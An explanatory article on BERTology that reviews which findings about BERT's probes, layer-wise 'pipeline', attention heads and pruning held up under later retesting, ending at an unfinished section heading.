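# What BERTology teaches about interpretability research on a single model

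## What was BERTology, and what did the 2020 survey of it conclude?

BERTology is the body of research, mostly from 2019 to 2021, that tried to explain the inner workings of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Researchers had published more than 150 studies of BERT by the end of 2020, and interpretability researchers still apply many of the same methods to much larger networks. Others have since retested the best-known findings, so we can now ask which ones held up and whether they apply to other models.

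### How BERT works

For each piece of a text, BERT produces a representation, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for that piece in its context. The word "bank" gets one representation in "bank account" and a different one in "bank of the river". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two versions of the model. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the large version has 24 layers and 340 million.

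Software first cuts the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". It also inserts two markers. CLS, short for "classification", goes at the start of every input, and its final vector serves as a summary when the task is to classify a whole text. SEP, the separator, marks where one sentence or passage ends and the next begins.

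Each piece enters the first layer as the sum of three vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or the second passage. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. Each head computes a query, key and value vector at every position. It scores the query at one position against the keys at every position and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", a head could carry information about "dog" to the position of "was". The layer combines the output of its heads, runs the result through a small network, and passes it on. Unlike in the GPT models, a head in BERT can use words to the right as well as to the left.

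BERT's main training task is to fill in missing words. The training software picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and BERT must predict the originals. If the software picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. In a second task, BERT judges whether one passage followed another in the source, which is true half the time. The training text contained 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

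All of this is pre-training. To apply BERT to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, a researcher fine-tunes it by adding one output layer and training the whole model a little further on labelled examples.

So many researchers studied BERT for three reasons. It set records on eleven language tasks at once, Google gave away the trained weights, and pre-training another BERT took a lot of computing. Pre-training took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips for the base version and on 64 for the large one, while fine-tuning took a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. Devlin and Chang (2018) predicted in the release announcement, *Open Sourcing BERT*, that most researchers who used BERT would never need to pre-train their own. As a result, a great many papers are based on the same few files of weights.

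### Four kinds of evidence

Fill-in-the-blank tests reuse BERT's training task. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) masked the last word of "A robin is a ___" and looked at which words BERT gave the highest probability. If "bird" is near the top, the model has some information about categories. The test needs no extra training, but it applies to the pre-trained model, and most people use BERT after fine-tuning.

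A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on BERT's representations while BERT itself stays fixed. For example, a researcher might collect the vectors for "walks" from many sentences, where it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information. But the probe has its own parameters, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to BERT, as Anna Rogers pointed out in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*.

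An attention map is a grid that shows, for each position in a text, how much weight a head gives to every other position. In "the dog chased the cat", a map might show a head that links "cat" strongly to "chased". A researcher can then check over thousands of sentences whether that head regularly links objects to their verbs. In 2019, researchers were already disputing whether such weights explain anything about the model's output.

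Ablation means disabling part of a model, or erasing information in it, to see what changes. If researchers switch off one head and the model's score on a question-answering test stays the same, the model did not need that head for that test. Pruning removes heads or weights permanently, either to shrink the model or to find which parts are essential.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The name comes from research on image models. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that when those researchers moved on to language models, they often reinvented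 methods that BERT researchers already had.

### The Primer's conclusions

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys this literature. The first version appeared in February 2020 and covered over 40 analysis studies. Rogers recalled in The Gradient that by June there were more than a hundred papers to cover. The final version, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), covers over 150, and it stopped there partly because the authors ran out of pages.

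The evidence that BERT represented syntax looked good. Probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical roles from its representations, and a learned transformation of the vectors could recover much of a sentence's grammatical tree. In fill-in-the-blank tests, BERT usually made the verb agree with its subject, even when the sentence was meaningless or a distracting clause separated the two. Researchers had not managed to extract full trees from the attention weights. Most found syntactic information strongest in the middle layers, but they disagreed about where simpler information, such as parts of speech, was easiest to find. This disagreement cast some doubt on the claim that BERT's layers follow the order of processing steps in older language software.

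Rogers and colleagues contrasted these findings with a surprising one. They wrote that BERT's predictions "were not altered" when Ettinger shuffled the words, truncated sentences or removed subjects and objects. They concluded that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need it for its tasks. They thought the latter more likely, since extra training on grammatical parsing had made little difference to performance on other tasks.

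Ettinger's own numbers are less dramatic. She took her items from experiments on human readers, and one set has 34 short passages that call for common sense. In one of them, a man scores a touchdown, and the reader must work out that he enjoys a good game of football, not baseball or Monopoly. BERT-large's top guess was the expected word in 35.3% of the passages. When she shuffled the first sentence, the figure fell to 17.4%, averaged over 100 shuffles. When she cut the second sentence down to the two words before the blank, it fell to 17.6%, and when she made both changes, it fell to 10%. Ettinger called this "a notable drop in accuracy". BERT-large still guessed the expected word for some items, many of which contained a giveaway word such as "touchdown" or "checkmate".

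Removing subjects and objects gave a mixed result. The test sentences described situations such as which customer a waitress had served. When a generic word replaced the object, BERT-base's top five guesses included the expected verb 26.1% of the time, down from 27.3%. For BERT-large, the figure fell from 37.5% to 18.2%. So the Primer's sentence is roughly right about BERT-base on this test, but wrong as a general statement.

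Later work has given more support to the broader suspicion behind it. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pre-trained models of BERT's type on sentences with the words in random order. They concluded that such models succeed on later tasks almost entirely because of statistics about which words occur together. This is compatible with the drop Ettinger found, because a model can use word order to fill in a blank and still need little information about it for the benchmarks of the day.

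The other weakness the Primer stressed was negation. In Ettinger's tests, both versions of BERT rated "bird" more likely than "tree" to complete "A robin is not a ___", and they made the same kind of mistake on every negative sentence in the set. They did better on sentences that a person might actually say, such as one about whether quitting is "not very" easy or difficult for smokers. On the negative sentences of this kind, BERT-base rated the true ending higher in 87.5% of cases and BERT-large in all of them, although "easy" and "difficult" often both ranked near the top. The Primer's statement that BERT does not "understand" negation omits these results.

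The tests were also small, as Ettinger acknowledged, with only 18 sentence pairs in the simple negation set. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023), which shares an author with the Primer, introduced two larger sets of about 750 pairs each. BERT-base's top five guesses included the right category for every affirmative sentence in the old set, but for only 55% to 58% of those in the new sets. The share of pairs in which adding "not" changed its top guess rose from 16.7% to 36% on one new set and 54% on the other. This does not overturn Ettinger's result, which used a different measure, because a changed guess can still be false. But it shows how much a conclusion could depend on 18 pairs. Shivagunde and colleagues estimated the old set's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models, at 0.01.

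The Primer reported that BERT had partial success with meaning more generally. BERT had some information about who does what to whom. For example, it rated tipping a chef as less likely than tipping a waiter, but more likely than tipping a robin. Probes could also recover types of entity, such as person or place. BERT handled numbers badly, partly because the word-piece software splits similar numbers into quite different chunks. When researchers swapped the names in a test of which expressions refer to the same person or thing, 85% of BERT's predictions changed, which suggests that it lacked a general concept of a name.

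BERT's world knowledge followed the same pattern. For some kinds of fact, having BERT fill in blanks such as "Cats like to chase ___" worked about as well as methods that rely on a purpose-built database. But BERT could not combine facts. It could supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its apparent knowledge was stereotype. Given an Italian-sounding name, BERT tended to predict that the person was Italian, even when the person was not.

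The Primer's last main conclusion was that BERT is much bigger than it needs to be. Many heads in the same layer show nearly the same attention patterns, and researchers had cut most layers down to a single head with little loss. They could remove 30% to 40% of the weights without harming performance on later tasks, and on some tasks disabling certain heads even raised the score. This redundancy helped engineers who wanted a smaller model, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain BERT head by head, because the model may not need a head that has a clear linguistic pattern. For example, the Primer notes that some heads seem to encode relations between an event and its participants, but disabling them might not hurt performance.

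### Its warnings and proposals

Rogers and colleagues were cautious about these findings. They noted that a probe can miss a pattern that is there, and that finding a pattern does not show that the model uses it. Different methods can also contradict one another. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, did worse than BERT under one technique for extracting grammatical trees and better under another. They therefore wrote that a single test is insufficient, though most studies had run only one.

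The Primer also questioned the other methods. Papers often illustrated attention with hand-picked examples. Ablation assumes that a given piece of knowledge sits in a particular head or layer, so removing that part shows little if the same information also exists elsewhere. Two studies using different models and methods reached opposite conclusions about whether the heads that survive pruning are the linguistically meaningful ones, and the Primer called the evidence inconclusive.

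The 2020 survey, "A Primer in BERTology", ended with four directions for research, including benchmarks that require verbal reasoning, because BERT had done well on existing ones partly through shortcuts in the data. It also proposed tests for the full range of linguistic competence, which would measure how sensitive a model is to changes in a sentence as well as its errors, and methods to teach models to reason with the facts they already store.

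The remaining proposal was to study what happens at inference time, when the model is producing an answer. Most papers had been about what BERT "knows", and far fewer about which of that knowledge it uses. One promising approach was "amnesic probing", in which researchers erase a particular kind of information from the model's representations and check whether its predictions get worse. When they erased part-of-speech information, the predictions did get worse.

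## Which findings from probes held up?

The best-known result from probes is the pipeline claim, according to which BERT's layers handle language in the same order as older language software, although nobody designed them to. That software labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, and then dealt with meaning, such as who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same person. A loose version of the claim has held up, because probes tend to find simple properties of a text in earlier layers than complex ones. But later tests gave little support to the idea that BERT has separate layers for grammar and for meaning.

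### How researchers measured the pipeline

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) trained probes for eight tasks. The simplest was part-of-speech tagging, and one of the more complex was coreference, where a probe has to decide, for example, whether "you" and "Tony" refer to the same person in "Thank you very much, Tony".

They measured in two ways where the information for each task sits. In the first, the probe received a mix of the vectors from all the layers and learned during training how much of each to use. For a word in BERT-base, the mixed vector is:

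γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + s₁₂h₁₂)

Here h₀ is the word's vector before the first layer, h₁ is its vector after layer 1, and so on. The mixing weights s₀ to s₁₂ are positive and add up to one, and γ is a single number that scales the result. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 12·s₁₂

A probe with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8 would have a centre of gravity of 6.

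The other measure, the expected layer, uses the probe's score. For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. One could use only h₀, the next could use h₀ and h₁, and so on up to the whole network. The gain at layer 5, written Δ₅, is the score of the probe that can use everything up to layer 5, minus the score of the probe that stops at layer 4. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

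expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 12·Δ₁₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂)

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" concluded that BERT encodes parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference, but that this order is not rigid. In one sentence, a baseball player "smoked" Toronto, meaning that he beat the team. The probes first classed "Toronto" as a place, then reclassed it as an organisation in later layers, after identifying it as the thing that got smoked. The paper also cautions that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

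An average can hide where the gains happen. Suppose a probe scores 60% with h₀ alone, layer 1 raises the score to 70%, layer 11 raises it to 80%, and no other layer changes it. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 11 × 10) / 20 = 6, even though layer 6 adds nothing.

The real data had a similar problem. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the published charts for the 24 layers of BERT-large. For all eight tasks, the biggest gain came in the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the very first. So tasks had high expected layers because small gains continued throughout the network, not because BERT suddenly solved them late. Niu and colleagues wrote that the three most semantic tasks could not be localised at all.

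The two measures also gave different results. The correlation with the order of the classical pipeline was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity. With only eight tasks, the weaker correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.44), but it isn't much evidence against a pipeline either.

### Does BERT have a pipeline?

In some of the conflicting tests that the Primer cited, probes for parts of speech and for chunking (splitting a sentence into short phrases) did best in the middle layers of both BERT-base and BERT-large, though these tasks were expected to be among the earliest stages. These results don't flatly contradict that expectation, because a probe can reach most of its final score in the first layers and still improve slightly until the middle. Still, there is no single answer to where BERT handles parts of speech.

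The choice of test sentences matters too. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the original results on BERT-base for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They then offered another explanation for the results, which is that some tasks involve words that are further apart. For several tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer rose as they included examples with a longer context length, the number of word pieces an example spans.

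The clearest case compares grammatical links with named entities, such as people and organisations. Within every range of context lengths, grammatical links had the lower expected layer. But if the grammatical examples all span nine or more word pieces and the entity examples span three to five, entities have the lower expected layer. A researcher who ignored length would therefore conclude that BERT finds entities first, even though it finds grammatical links first in examples of equal length.

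Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths for each task. This makes the exact order hard to rely on, although the data still rule out most of the 5,040 possible orders, and many of the 196 require quite artificial mixes of examples.

More recent evidence points to a progression from small structures to large ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the expected layer with a probe that recovers grammatical trees. In BERT, small units such as noun phrases emerged in the lower layers, and the links between the main verb and its direct dependents emerged in higher ones. This looks like a real pattern, but larger structures also tend to span more words, so length may explain part of it.

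The pipeline claim is weakest where it separates syntax from semantics. Niu and colleagues reanalysed results from ten other probing tasks on BERT-base, which an earlier study had sorted into surface, syntactic and semantic. Surface tasks, such as guessing a sentence's length, peaked in layers 3 and 4. All three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic ones. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.60 across all ten tasks, but 0.27 without the surface tasks. Many of the differences between layers were also tiny. For example, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points in identifying a sentence's tense.

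They then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word position, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The rank correlation was 0.50 for all ten tasks but 0.13 for the syntactic and semantic ones. The layer that GridLoc weighted most changed from sentence to sentence and from one run of the probe to another, even though BERT stayed the same. The word it weighted most varied much less. For tense, this was usually the verb or an ending such as "-ed", regardless of the layer.

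Niu and colleagues judged the evidence for the pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They thought the data fitted equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers. One weakness in their argument, which a reviewer pointed out, is that three of the five "semantic" tasks test tense, subject number and object number, which are arguably matters of grammar. If the reviewer is right, it isn't surprising that these tasks peak alongside the syntactic ones. A cleaner set of tasks might show more separation, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

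### Why a high score can mislead

All of these studies rely on scores that may reflect the probe as much as BERT. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might always be labelled 17 and "ran" 4. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

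They tested ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, and not BERT. On vectors from ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points. Because the hidden-layer probe could memorise even random labels so well, its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

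The control task also changed the comparison between layers, the kind of comparison the pipeline claim depends on. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Part of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may be that its vectors make it easier to identify each word.

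Niu and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Pimentel and colleagues (2020), who argue that BERT cannot add linguistic information to a sentence by processing it, because everything in its vectors comes from the sentence. A powerful enough probe could work out the grammar from the raw words. On this view, the useful question is how easy the information is to extract.

Voita and Titov (2020) built a measure around that question in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. It is based on how many bits one person needs to send another the correct labels for a set of words when both already have BERT's vectors for those words. For 1,000 words with four possible labels, sending the labels directly takes 2,000 bits. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, the message can be much shorter. In the simplest version, the two people train the same probe on a small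 batch of labels, use it to encode the next batch, retrain on all the labels so far, and repeat. A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well produces a long message, even if its final accuracy is high. Dividing the 2,000 bits by the length of the actual message gives a compression score, where 1 means that the vectors didn't help.

### Beyond the original BERT

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) tested the pipeline on Dutch text with BERTje, which was trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages. The four tasks ranged from parts of speech to coreference. Both models roughly followed the classical order, which the paper suggests is a general feature of models based on BERT. The most informative layers came earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje.

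De Vries and colleagues looked more closely at parts of speech, training a separate probe on each set of vectors, 13 for each of two models. All 26 probes gave the right answer for 85% of the test data, which left 1,720 harder cases. On these, accuracy on nouns rose quickly, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for more layers. Accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, where the two became hard to tell apart. So even the simplest stage of the supposed pipeline is spread over much of the network.

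Models with different training tasks differ more in where they hold linguistic information. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that a second network has replaced. On five tasks, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. A researcher who used BERT's best layer for a task would therefore often be looking in the wrong part of ELECTRA.

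Fayyaz and colleagues used compression scores because they distrusted mixing weights. If one layer produces much shorter vectors than the others, a probe has to give that layer a large weight to use it, regardless of how much information it contains. XLNet's input vectors are far shorter than those of its later layers, and an earlier study took the resulting large weight as a sign that XLNet relied on its input vectors for coreference. BERT's vectors are about the same length in every layer, so the problem is less serious for the original pipeline result.

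Accuracy-type scores and compression scores can also rank models differently. On coreference, XLNet scored slightly higher than BERT on the usual accuracy-type measure (91.3 against 91.2), but BERT had the higher compression (4.6 against 4.0). The comparison isn't exact, because the accuracy-type score used a mix of all layers and the compression score came from the best single layer.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) is the broadest test, with probes of 25 models from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger and more recent model. The October 2025 version, which had a different title, covered eight tasks in English and reported that the old order persists in modern models, with syntax in early layers, meaning and entities in the middle, and discourse later. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 focuses on lexical identity (which dictionary word a form belongs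 to, as "walked" belongs to "walk") and inflection (such as tense or plural) in six languages. Linear probes recovered inflection throughout each model, while lexical identity was prominent early and weakened with depth.

Li and Subramani also ran control tasks. Selectivity was around 40 to 60 percentage points for inflection in most languages, but close to zero for lexical identity. This suggests that the lexical identity probes had largely memorised the words. If a probe can recover a plural from every layer, its score gives little indication of where the model computed the plural.

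### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that BERT uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested for use with a method that the Primer had singled out as promising. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's vectors, removed the directions that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing that many can do damage whatever they encode.

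Erasing information about parts of speech hurt BERT's predictions much more than the random control did. Probes could also recover where phrases begin and end well, but erasing that information made almost no difference. Across properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may remove related information too, but it gives much better evidence that BERT uses a property than a probe's score alone.

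The same gap shows up in newer models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with more accurate syntax probes are also better at grammar. They probed 32 open models and tested whether each one preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. The probe results didn't predict how well the models did on these tests. Researchers therefore can't use a syntax probe as a substitute for testing what a model does, though this result doesn't show that any particular model ignores the syntax in its vectors.

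Li and Subramani found something similar when they changed the vectors directly, for example by adding a direction associated with the past tense. In models whose middle layers have most of their variation in very few dimensions, these changes worked less well in those layers, even though probe accuracy stayed high. The researchers measured success by whether a probe's prediction changed, so we don't know from this experiment how the changes would affect the text a model writes.

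Researchers can also mislabel what they find. To interpret a direction in BERT's vectors, or a single neuron, they often collect the sentences that produce the highest values and look for what those sentences have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The top sentences in one collection often had a clear common theme, but the top sentences for the same direction in another collection had a different theme that seemed just as clear. Each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so a direction that responds to something complicated can look as if it stands for one simple concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every such interpretation on more than one dataset.

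### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that BERT's representations contain a good deal of easily extracted grammatical information. The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, because erasing that information also damages BERT's predictions. For most other properties, researchers have shown that the information is present but have much less evidence that BERT uses it.

The pipeline claim holds on average. Surface features are easiest to recover in BERT's early layers, and larger or longer-range structures tend to need more layers. Similar trends appear in Dutch, in multilingual BERT and, according to the October 2025 results, in much newer models. The stronger claim that particular layers handle grammar first and then meaning is not well supported. Researchers also can't assume that a feature found at a given layer in BERT will appear at the same layer in a model with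 a different training task.

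## Which findings about attention heads held up?

Some of BERT's attention heads track particular grammatical relations, and that finding has held up well. Researchers have had much less success in showing that attention weights explain a model's answers, or that BERT needs the heads with clear linguistic patterns. One of the most durable findings is that some heads have almost no effect much of the time.

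### Heads that track grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads by taking the other word that got the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. They checked the predictions against annotated sentences from the Wall Street Journal and compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the best such rule picks the word two places to the left, which finds the verb in "chased the cat". This rule was right 40% of the time, compared with 86.8% for one head in layer 8.

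In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads. For each relation, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head and of the best fixed-distance rule.

| Relation | Clark and colleagues: best head | Fixed distance | Htut and colleagues: best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
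| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The two studies' results for objects are almost identical. For subjects, the best head beat the rule by 13 points in BERT-base and by 20 in BERT-large. For modifiers, the advantage was 7 to 9 points in BERT-base and only about 5 in BERT-large. These differences are hard to interpret because the studies used different texts, and because Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link. Htut and colleagues considered their results consistent with the earlier ones.

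Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT-large with random weights, and its best head found only 12.9% of objects, so the result can't be explained by luck in picking the best of several hundred heads. The exact figure depends on the checkpoint. The 86.4% comes from the version of BERT-large that ignores capitalization, while the version that keeps it scored 77.4% and RoBERTa scored 69.3%.

Neither study found a head that handles grammar in general. The best single head in BERT-base correctly identified 34.5% of grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention of all the heads, plus information about the words themselves, it identified 77%. So the attention weights contain a lot of grammatical information, but it is spread over many heads.

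Many other heads have no obvious linguistic role. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Four types were simple: attention to the neighbouring words, attention to markers such as CLS and SEP, a mix of those two, and roughly even attention across a sentence. Only the fifth type, which varied with the input, seemed likely to reflect linguistic structure. It made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the fine-tuning task. The distinction isn't sharp, though. In English a verb's subject is often the word right before it, so a head that always attends to the previous word will capture some grammar.

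Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link an event to its participants, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". In 473 short sentences, two of the 144 heads stood out for attending to these links. To test whether BERT needed them, the researchers disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to every position. Disabling either of these two heads did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks. Disabling some other heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer raised the score on one task by 3.2 points. That task had the smallest dataset, so some of the gain may be noise.

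### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Even if a head reliably tracks grammatical objects across thousands of sentences, its attention weights may not explain why the model gave a particular answer. But people often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, using recurrent networks with a single attention layer rather than BERT. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

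Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. They compared attention with how much the output changes when a word is deleted and with how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and these measures was between 0.30 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random, many predictions barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model's attention fell mostly on "waste", and they could move it to "was" without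 changing the model's confidence that the review was negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second test. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text. A film review in the dataset averages 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number, so there are bound to be many sets of weights that give the same result. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. On one news dataset, a model that gave every word equal weight scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention.

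Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights couldn't differ as much as in the hand-made cases. They then gave each set of weights to a much simpler model that sees every word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The alternative weights did much worse than the original ones on three of the four datasets and equally well on the fourth.

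Jain and Wallace established that a word that attention highlights isn't necessarily the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply established that learned attention weights still contain real information about which words are important. They concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its answer. Interpretability research needs faithful explanations, and on that point their experiment supports the sceptics, since they too found models with the same predictions and different attention.

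The warning probably applies to BERT as well. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arose because each vector in a recurrent network already mixes in information from other words. The same is true in BERT after the first layer, so a head that attends to the position of "cat" is also attending to information from other words.

### Weights and vector sizes

Attention weights are also only half of what a head computes. The other half is the transformed vector that each weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both factors:

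contribution of a position = attention weight × length of its transformed vector

Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.8, but the transformed vector there has a length of 0.1. That position contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Another position gets a weight of 0.2, but its vector has a length of 2, so it contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The first position would look four times as important as the second on an attention map, but it contributes a fifth as much.

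Vector length matters most for the markers and punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that SEP gets very large attention weights but has short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Short vectors also reduce the contribution of common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

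The correction takes little compute, so there is little reason to look at raw attention weights alone. Attention is still not a full explanation, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

### Do the interpretable heads matter?

Researchers have tried to answer this by pruning, but as the Primer noted, two studies came to opposite conclusions.

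In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models whose encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) has 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, then trained the model further with a penalty on every gate that stayed open. In an English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score out of 100 for translation quality. The heads with recognisable functions were removed last. Some attended to the previous or next word, some followed grammatical relations, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When very few heads remained, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. This suggests that the model depended more on these functions than on the particular heads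 that performed them.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did a comparable study of BERT-base, which Rogers later described in The Gradient. They started from the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could match its performance if trained alone. They fine-tuned BERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, using five random seeds per task that changed only the starting weights of the added output layer. Then they repeatedly removed the heads and other components with the lowest importance scores, stopping before performance fell below 90% of the full model's.

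The heads that survived differed considerably between the five seeds, whereas roughly the same heads should have survived each time if BERT relied on particular heads for its linguistic knowledge. Agreement between the seeds was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few heads survived with all five seeds, but these were no more likely than others to have the varied attention pattern that might reflect linguistic structure (a correlation of 0.015, or 0.025 after Kobayashi's correction).

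The choice of heads hardly seemed to matter. A random subnetwork of the same size, reset to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned again, usually did about as well as the selected one. Even subnetworks built mainly from the rejected parts averaged 0.67 across the tasks, about the same as a decent recurrent model from before BERT. A randomly pruned BERT with random starting weights averaged 0.52, so the rejected parts contained something useful.

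The studies differ in too many ways to conclude that the interpretable heads matter for translation but not for BERT. Translation into Russian requires a good deal of grammar, while a model can do well on many GLUE tasks through shortcuts in the data. Voita and colleagues let the model adapt as it lost heads, whereas Prasanna and colleagues ranked heads by an importance score, and most heads scored about equally low. As Rogers noted in The Gradient, that could mean that most heads are redundant, or that the score isn't sensitive enough to distinguish them.

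The studies also counted different kinds of heads as interpretable. Voita and colleagues included heads that attend to neighbouring words, and these were among the most important in their models. Prasanna and colleagues classed such heads as uninteresting, yet found that many of the heads that survived pruning in BERT were of this kind. So part of the conflict is about definitions. Settling the rest would require running both pruning methods on both models with the same definition.

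### Watching the heads form

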